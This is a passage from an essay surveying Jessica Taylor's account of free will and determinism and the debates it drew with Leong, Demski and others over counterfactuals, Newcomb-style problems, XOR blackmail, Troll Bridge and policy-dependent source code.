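Another commenter objected to the claim that an agent "may" falsify a statement about its action. If determinism is true, an agent that is going to press left will not press right, so it can refute "I will press left" on some occasions and not on others. Saying it can always do so assumes the freedom in dispute. This objection would be decisive against an argument that determinism is false. But Taylor openly assumes freedom and then asks whether a contradiction follows, which is a legitimate way to check consistency.

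The check is incomplete, however. C is supposed to match the agent under every policy the agent may adopt, but C has only one program. Given the same observations, one program can't match both a policy of pressing left and a policy of pressing right. If we keep the program fixed and imagine the agent adopting the other policy, we return to the robot's logical counterfactual. Taylor's tests do not remove this difficulty, because they concern what the agent can find out and when. So the essay does not refute determinism, but it makes a reasonable, unfinished case that an agent can believe in its own freedom and in a deterministic computer without finding a contradiction.

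### Whose viewpoint counts

The longest dispute began when a commenter wrote that there is no free will in a world with perfect predictors, because such a predictor could work out what a program will do before anyone runs it, and the program can then only learn what it was always going to do. Taylor answered that nothing blocks her at the moment of decision, since she never tries to take an action and finds that C prevents it. In her view, the apparent conflict comes from confusing her perspective with that of an outside predictor, who should regard her action as settled even though she need not.

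A critic responded that this preserves only the illusion of freedom, because the third-person view overrides the first-person one. The critic compared this to people who feel like a million dollars but are not millionaires unless the money is in the bank. Taylor compared the two views to reference frames in special relativity, where an outside observer may measure her speed as lower than she does and neither is mistaken. She also denied that there is any view from nowhere, and said that what we call a third-person perspective is a first-person perspective from another time and place.

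In *Puzzles for Physicalists*, Taylor supports this with examples of reference. A computer can use the address 127.0.0.1 to refer to itself even without an Internet connection, and it would be absurd for it to find itself through an address unique in the whole universe. Map coordinates that seem to identify a dog from no particular standpoint could also fit a dog on another Earth, if the universe is large enough. Taylor concludes that even "the physical world" refers to something only from a particular standpoint. Her critic granted that words may work like this but denied that it tells us anything about the things themselves, and complained that "fundamental" has more than one meaning. Taylor replied that "entities in themselves" also refers to something, so the same conclusion applies to it. But a mountain's height does not depend on where people stand, even though they must describe the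 mountain from somewhere.

The critic's other reply was that relativity is not relativism. In Einstein's theory some quantities are relative to an observer, but others, such as the speed of light, are the same for everyone, so Taylor needed a specific reason to treat determinism as relative. She gave the example of her own post, saying that whether she would write it was not yet determined a few days beforehand but was determined afterwards. The critic said that under determinism the belief that it was not yet determined was simply false. Taylor then admitted that the word "determined" was confusing and that she should have said "already happened". The critic agreed that what has already happened depends on when you ask, but could not see what this had to do with determinism.

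I think the critic won this exchange about determinism, though Taylor was defending something slightly different.

In the thread she uses "determined" to mean "independent of future choices", and in that sense what has been determined does vary with the standpoint. Philosophers usually define determinism without reference to choices or standpoints, and observers in different frames can agree about whether it holds.

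Ismael draws more from relativity. Light travels about 300,000 kilometres in a second, so what happens here one second from now may depend on radiation that is still 200,000 kilometres away, and no signal from it can have arrived yet. An agent's causal past therefore doesn't fix even the next second. Relativity also gives no frame-independent answer to whether such distant events have already happened. Ismael suggests that "fixed" should mean something like "unalterable from here and now", which is close to what Taylor wanted. She keeps determinism for the world as a whole. This openness is modest, though. For a well-shielded computer, it may amount to the chance that a stray particle will flip a bit, and a forecaster who ignores that chance will still predict the computer almost perfectly.

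### Counterfactuals without agency

In *Comments on A critical agential account of free will, causation, and physics* (2022), Chris Leong objects to an earlier step in the argument. Leong accepts falsification as a starting point but denies that it implies agency. Leong argues that agents in a deterministic universe can drop two different weights, see them land together and so refute the theory that heavier things fall faster. Calling a theory falsifiable when nobody has run the experiment requires us to talk about what would happen if someone ran it, but not to claim that anyone could have run it.

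Taylor answered that the two ways of talking seemed "pretty much equivalent". She also argued that rival theories disagree only if their predictions would differ in some possible situation. If on one theory all swans are white, and on another there are black swans in a certain lake, we can test them by looking in that lake, and finding such an experiment involves making choices. Leong agreed that disagreement requires such a possible situation, and took this as one more reason to think that counterfactuals are so basic that only other counterfactuals can explain them. But Leong still saw a difference, because a determinist can consider a purely hypothetical experiment while holding that the course of the universe ruled it out from the beginning.

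Leong is right that the claims differ. The two theories about swans describe the lake differently even if nobody can reach it. But Taylor's definitions depend on the agent's abilities, as they did with the match. If she gave up "could" and kept only "would", she would have to take counterfactuals as given, when part of her aim was to derive the consequences of actions from agency. Taylor and Leong each leave something unexplained, but Leong's starting point has the advantage that determinists can accept it.

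In a later post, Leong described counterfactuals as an attempt to carry the idea of having options over into a deterministic picture of the world. People start out thinking that they could really take any of several options and that they should choose the best one. Then they learn that the universe is essentially deterministic, and they have to find something in it that roughly corresponds to an option. In causal decision theory, this means imagining that an agent about to turn left is magically altered at the last instant and turns right. Leong sees no reason to expect a neat translation, because options have no natural place in the deterministic picture.

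Taylor replied that there is no obvious reason to develop a theory of decisions unless agents really can choose. One could still give each action a score, but there would be no sense in which anyone "can" pick the highest-scoring one. Leong answered that counterfactuals are convenient stories shaped by evolved instincts, and asked why the choices in them need to be actual. Elsewhere Leong compared this to rounding numbers in a calculation, which people do without believing that the numbers are whole. An AI system might likewise model its situation as though it had free will without believing that it does.

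Drescher's choice machine counts against Taylor here. A chess program needs to score its possible moves even though its code determines which one it makes. Taylor could respond that the programmer who decides to include the scores is also choosing, and that nobody can treat their own choice as a convenient story while making it. That may be true, but it describes what deliberating is like, and Leong can agree with it.

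### Taylor and Drescher

Taylor says her disagreement with Drescher over whether the future is already determined is mainly about metaphysics, and she does not expect to predict the results of experiments differently from him. Both would expect the forecast in the sealed envelope to come true and a contrary agent to falsify the forecast on the screen. Drescher would say that the action was already settled when the operators sealed the envelope, and Taylor would ask from whose point of view it was settled.

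## What the account implies for decisions and for counterfactuals

Taylor and Drescher would expect the same experimental results, but an agent also needs a way to decide what to do. Taylor derives one from her account and calls it subjective implication decision theory. The agent uses its own beliefs to work out what reward each policy implies, then adopts the policy with the highest implied reward. Taylor assumes the agent observes its rewards, as a program does in reinforcement learning, so it can test beliefs of the form "if I do this, I will get that". She admits the rule is ambiguous when the agent knows too little for its beliefs to imply a definite reward.

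In the 5-and-10 problem, the computer C physically picks up the bill, so the agent needs two beliefs to connect its choice with its reward. Since the agent effectively runs on C, it believes that if it chooses the $10 bill at time t, C does too. It also believes that if C chooses the $10 bill at time t, C will be holding it by time t + k, where k is the longest that picking up a bill can take. These beliefs imply that choosing the $10 bill brings a reward of 10. By the same reasoning, choosing the $5 bill brings a reward of 5, so the agent takes the $10 bill.

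### Twins and predictors

The twin prisoner's dilemma adds a second computer, C′, which starts in the same state as C and follows the same rules. Each computer either cooperates or defects. The agent receives 10 if C′ cooperates, plus 1 if C defects. Both computers have the same observations until the reward arrives, so they must act alike. The agent therefore believes that it will get 10 if it cooperates, since both computers will cooperate, and 1 if it defects, since both will defect, so it cooperates.

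An agent that follows causal decision theory imagines changing C's output alone. C has no effect on C′, so the agent holds the output of C′ fixed. If C′ cooperates, defecting raises the reward from 10 to 11, and if C′ defects, it raises the reward from 0 to 1. The agent therefore defects, its twin does the same, and the agent ends up with 1. Taylor's agent avoids this because it asks what follows from "my action", which it believes is linked to both computers.

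Many people on LessWrong would explain the cooperation by identifying the agent with the algorithm that both computers run. DiGiovanni points out in *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform* that the intuition that one should cooperate with an exact copy isn't an argument for this view, since someone who thinks of agents as physical things can also cooperate by using evidential decision theory. Taylor's derivation supports this point, because her agent cooperates without being identical with any computation.

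In Newcomb's problem, Taylor's agent believes that the Predictor filled box A if and only if the agent will take box A alone. This belief implies that taking only box A yields $1,000,000 and taking both boxes yields $1,000, so the agent takes only box A. The agent can refute "I will take only box A" at will, and given its beliefs, doing so also refutes "box A is full". It therefore has no reason to assume, as the usual argument for taking both boxes does, that the contents of box A stay the same whatever it does.

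### Where the rule departs from functional decision theory

Counterfactual mugging involves a coin toss. After heads, the Predictor asks the agent for $10. After tails, the Predictor gives the agent $1,000,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay after heads. Heads and tails never both happen, so the agent can't test a claim that links what the Predictor does after tails to what the agent does after heads. To state the problem in her terms, Taylor therefore has the Predictor make its prediction before the toss, without telling the agent, so that after heads there is a prediction to compare with the agent's choice.

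Once the agent has seen heads, its beliefs imply that paying costs $10 and refusing costs nothing, so it refuses. Before the toss, a plan to pay was worth ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $10 = $499,995 on average, and a plan to refuse was worth nothing. The agent therefore makes a decision it would earlier have wished to avoid, which Taylor calls a dynamic inconsistency. She suspects the cause is closed individualism, which here means treating the agent as a single subject with one linear lifetime, but she does not develop an alternative.

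In the usual version of XOR blackmail, named after the logical operation "exclusive or", a homeowner worries about termites, which would cost $1,000,000. A reliable predictor knows whether the house has termites, and sends a letter demanding $1,000 if either the house has termites or the homeowner will pay on receiving the letter, but not both. The predictor explains this arrangement in the letter. In reply to a reader's question, Taylor confirmed that an agent following her rule pays. Once it has the letter, the agent believes that it will have no termites and lose $1,000 if it pays, and that it will have termites and lose $1,000,000 if it refuses.

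But paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites. Suppose that one house in 100 has them. Homeowners who would always refuse lose $10,000 on average. Those who would always pay have termites just as often and also pay $1,000 in the other 99 cases, so they lose $10,990 on average. Yet Taylor's tests don't distinguish what paying brings about from what it merely reveals, because no homeowner who gets the letter can refute "if I pay, there are no termites" by paying. In the barometer example, the agent could expose a mere correlation by pushing the needle, but here the predictor foresees the intervention.

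David Lewis made a similar complaint that evidential decision theory endorses managing the news and treats the ostrich as rational. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein agree, but they deny that Newcomb's problem shows this, since functional decision theory also favours taking one box and doesn't give ostrich-like advice. They offer a new case instead. XOR blackmail already makes the complaint hard for Taylor to dismiss, because her agent pays $1,000 for what amounts to good news.

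| Problem | Taylor's rule | Evidential | Causal | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | cooperate | cooperate | defect | cooperate |
| Newcomb's problem | one box | one box | two boxes | one box |
| Counterfactual mugging, after heads | refuse | refuse | refuse | pay |
| XOR blackmail, after the letter | pay | pay | refuse | refuse |

An agent that follows functional decision theory pays after heads because the same decision function earns it $1,000,000 after tails. It refuses the blackmailer because an agent that would refuse receives no letter when the house is sound. In both problems, a prediction makes the agent's response matter in situations that its observations have already ruled out. Unlike Taylor's rule, functional decision theory takes those situations into account.

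Taylor originally wrote that her rule also differed from evidential decision theory. When a reader pointed out that the two agreed on every problem in her post, she accepted that they were quite similar and changed the text. Her agent uses implications where an evidential agent uses probabilities, so it also has the problem of spurious proofs.

### One program, one policy

The rule requires the agent to compare several policies, but only one is logically possible if the agent effectively runs on C and C runs a single program M. The agent can accept this without knowing which policy it is, because it hasn't worked out what M returns. Suppose M returns "take the $10". Before acting, the agent can still reason from "I take the $5" to "C takes the $5" and on to a reward of 5. Someone who has worked out what M returns can derive a contradiction from the same assumption. Distinguishing the agent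 from its computer therefore postpones the robot's problem without solving it. Taylor proposed two answers in the post that introduced the robot.

The first is counterfactual nonrealism, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened had the agent acted otherwise. There are only the actions it takes and the observations it receives. While deliberating, the agent doesn't know what it will do, so it can consider several material conditionals and choose the action with the best guaranteed result. These conditionals stop being useful once it knows what it did. If it knows that it took $10 instead of $5, for example, every conditional that begins "if I took the $5" is vacuously true.

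This makes it hard for one agent to judge another, a problem Taylor calls global accounting. Suppose a chess coach has worked out that a program will move its bishop. The coach can't use such conditionals to say whether castling would have been better, because the coach knows the program won't castle, which makes "if it castles, it wins" and "if it castles, it loses" both true for the coach. One commenter argued that this relativism isn't serious because whoever knows more is more right. But here the coach knows more, and that knowledge is why the coach can't use these conditionals to evaluate castling. Nonrealism also doesn't resolve the inconsistency in counterfactual mugging.

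Taylor's second answer is policy-dependent source code. If the robot had been disposed to take action Y on reading that its code was "A", its policy would have been different. The same code can't generate two policies, so its code would have been different too, perhaps "B", and it would have read "B" instead. Its action would then have depended on how the alternative policy responds to reading "B". The robot's mistake was to vary its action while holding fixed what it had read.

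This avoids the contradiction. It also suits updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan that looks best before it has observed anything, because it compares whole policies. But Taylor has to give up the assumption that what an agent sees depends only on what it has already done. In her account, the code the agent reads depends on its entire policy, including what it does after reading the code. If the code had been "B", the programmers would have to have written "B", so something before that would have to have been different too. Taylor said that tracing these differences back would eventually lead to different initial conditions, laws of physics, random events or facts about where the agent is located.

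Taylor also agreed with a reader that nothing singles out one alternative program. Another reader proposed using "A" with a single change, so that it returns Y in this situation, and compared this to Pearl's treatment of counterfactuals. Taylor accepted this as one version of her idea. This version keeps the change to the code small, but it still requires an explanation of how the programmers came to write the exception.

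### Demski's objections

Abram Demski, who worked on embedded agency at MIRI, criticised both answers. He was moving away from nonrealism, but thought a nonrealist should use conditional probabilities instead of material conditionals. One of his reasons was the Troll Bridge problem, in which a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it because of faulty reasoning. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing leads to an explosion. If it crossed anyway, its reasoning would be faulty, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if the agent can prove that crossing leads to an explosion, crossing does lead to one. By Löb's theorem, the agent can then prove, without the initial assumption, that crossing leads to an explosion, so it avoids a bridge it could have crossed safely.

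Taylor conceded that Troll Bridge is a problem for agents that play chicken with the universe, and that nonrealists probably need such agents. Demski thought ordinary conditional probability is too similar to material implication to help. He preferred to treat conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio of two other probabilities.

Demski thought policy-dependent code seemed to move the contradictions from the program to the history of how people wrote it. He also asked how an agent could know which code produces which behaviour unless it learned from its own reasoning. Taylor replied that her agent would learn from logical results but would choose its policy as if it had made no observations. Demski both liked and disliked treating logical and empirical uncertainty so differently.

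His most detailed objection concerned an agent that repeatedly chooses between left, which always gives a reward of 10, and right, which gives 5. To evaluate going right, the agent has to imagine a world in which its code makes it go right despite all its experience. The most plausible such world may be very different from its own. Perhaps the 5-and-10 problem hardly ever occurs there, and going right usually earns 100. The agent would then go right for a reward that isn't available in its actual situation.

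Taylor answered that logical counterfactuals are at least as strange. If an agent whose code maximises its reward goes right, we could suppose that going right maximises reward after all, that the agent is maximising something else, or that it isn't a maximiser. Logical counterfactuals require us to suppose the first, which she found the weirdest. An agent that intends to go right on its hundredth turn should expect to learn that its code does not purely maximise reward.

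Demski then imagined programs with built-in exceptions. The Nth program goes right once it has played at least N turns and has gone right at most 1/N of the time. If a tenth of the worlds containing such programs are far better than the real one, then by about N = 10 the agent will find a better world whose program goes right. Whenever its own share of right turns falls to 10 percent, the agent goes right again, as that program would, because going left would prove that it doesn't live in the better world. As a result, it averages about 9.5 per turn when it could easily get 10.

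Demski admitted that he was reasoning loosely, and Taylor had not specified how her agent would weigh such worlds. She granted that these worlds might be weird in a problematic way and compared the case to the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. An evidential agent may avoid smoking there because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. Demski found the approach more plausible after her explanation but still expected his objection to defeat it. Taylor makes a good case that the alternative worlds are coherent, but she doesn't explain in her reply why their rewards should guide a choice in this one.

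### A decision that uses up its starting point

Taylor returned to nonrealism in her linear logic post, which models the 5-and-10 problem. In linear logic a premise can be used up, like a dollar that buys either a candy bar or a gumball from a vending machine, but not both. In the model, the premise that gets used up is the agent's starting position. One rule exchanges it for an end position and $5, and another for an end position and $10. The agent looks for the proof that ends with the most money, and carrying out the proof means taking the bill.

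Taking a bill also produces a record of the action, such as "I took the ten", and this record is the agent's only basis for inferring what M returns.

The proof system allows a proof in which the agent takes the $5 and another in which it takes the $10, but the agent can carry out only one, because each uses up the starting position. For the same reason, the logic can't express both what happens if the agent takes the $5 and what happens if it takes the $10 as facts about one situation. Taylor compares the proof system to a map and the logic to the territory. The map includes both routes, though the agent will travel only one. This gives nonrealism a precise form. It prevents the agent, before acting, from using the argument that M permits only one policy, but it doesn't refute that argument.

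A commenter asked what linear logic added, since Taylor's way of avoiding spurious proofs was already known. *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* also presents avoiding them as a minor achievement. It attributes them to using a logical "if" where a counterfactual one belongs, and concludes that it isn't especially hard to invent a system without that specific bug.

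Taylor has said she discussed spurious proofs only in an appendix, because she expected readers close to MIRI to ask about them. Her main aim was a well-defined model in which an agent has choices and believes that they match the output of a particular program. She also claimed practical advantages over an earlier approach in which an agent searches for proofs about its own actions. Her model needs no infinite search, handles multi-step decisions more elegantly, and works for an agent that doesn't know its own code. These are real advantages, but the model contains no fact about what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently, so it won't satisfy a critic who wants one.

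### Taylor's changes of mind

Taylor was a nonrealist until shortly before she wrote the post with the two answers. In that post, she favoured policy-dependent code because it seemed to solve global accounting and the inconsistency in counterfactual mugging. The linear logic model then moved her back towards nonrealism, though she was still not confident. She had become less worried about global accounting and more worried that policy-dependent code requires a collection of deterministic universes instead of one.

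Taylor called parts of the 2020 essay underspecified or problematic in a comment on the post *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. In the same comment, she still endorsed the linear logic post and wrote that policy-dependent code works less well than she had once thought. Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, published the UDT post on 13 September 2023. It lists the definition of logical counterfactuals among several problems he considered unsolved.

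Taylor has since written about many other subjects. The titles of her posts from 2025 and early January 2026 mention moral naturalism, inverted qualia, encrypted consciousness and complex conjugates in quantum mechanics, and none indicates a revision of the 2020 account.

### Acts the agent thinks impossible

The subjective naturalism of Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein offers another way to treat options that an agent's code rules out. Its austerity requirement excludes what the agent believes is impossible, which may be less than what is actually impossible. In Savage's framework, an act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state of the world, and the agent has to rank all such functions, including absurd ones such as making a nuclear attack depend on a coin flip. Savage's agent also assigns no probabilities to its own acts.

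The framework of Jeffrey and Bolker puts acts, states and consequences into a single collection of propositions. Each proposition A has a probability P(A) and a second measure v(A), and its desirability is

U(A) = v(A) / P(A)

Let A be "I take the $5 bill", with a desirability of 5. If the agent gives A a probability of 10 percent, v(A) is 0.5. If it gives A a probability of 0.1 percent, v(A) is 0.005, but the desirability is still 5. At a probability of zero, the ratio of v(A) to the probability of A is undefined, and the agent leaves A out of its deliberation. An agent that hasn't worked out what M returns can give both options a nonzero probability and therefore compare them, even though M permits only one.

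This resembles counterfactual nonrealism but improves on it by assigning no value to an act known to be impossible, whereas with material conditionals such an act has every consequence at once. Demski's worry about ratios and Troll Bridge may apply here too, since desirability is a ratio. The framework doesn't settle whether to pay the blackmailer, because both evidential and causal decision theorists can use it. Herrmann also thinks it needs additions to represent how an agent comes to see itself as having control over something, which Taylor's account assumes from the start.
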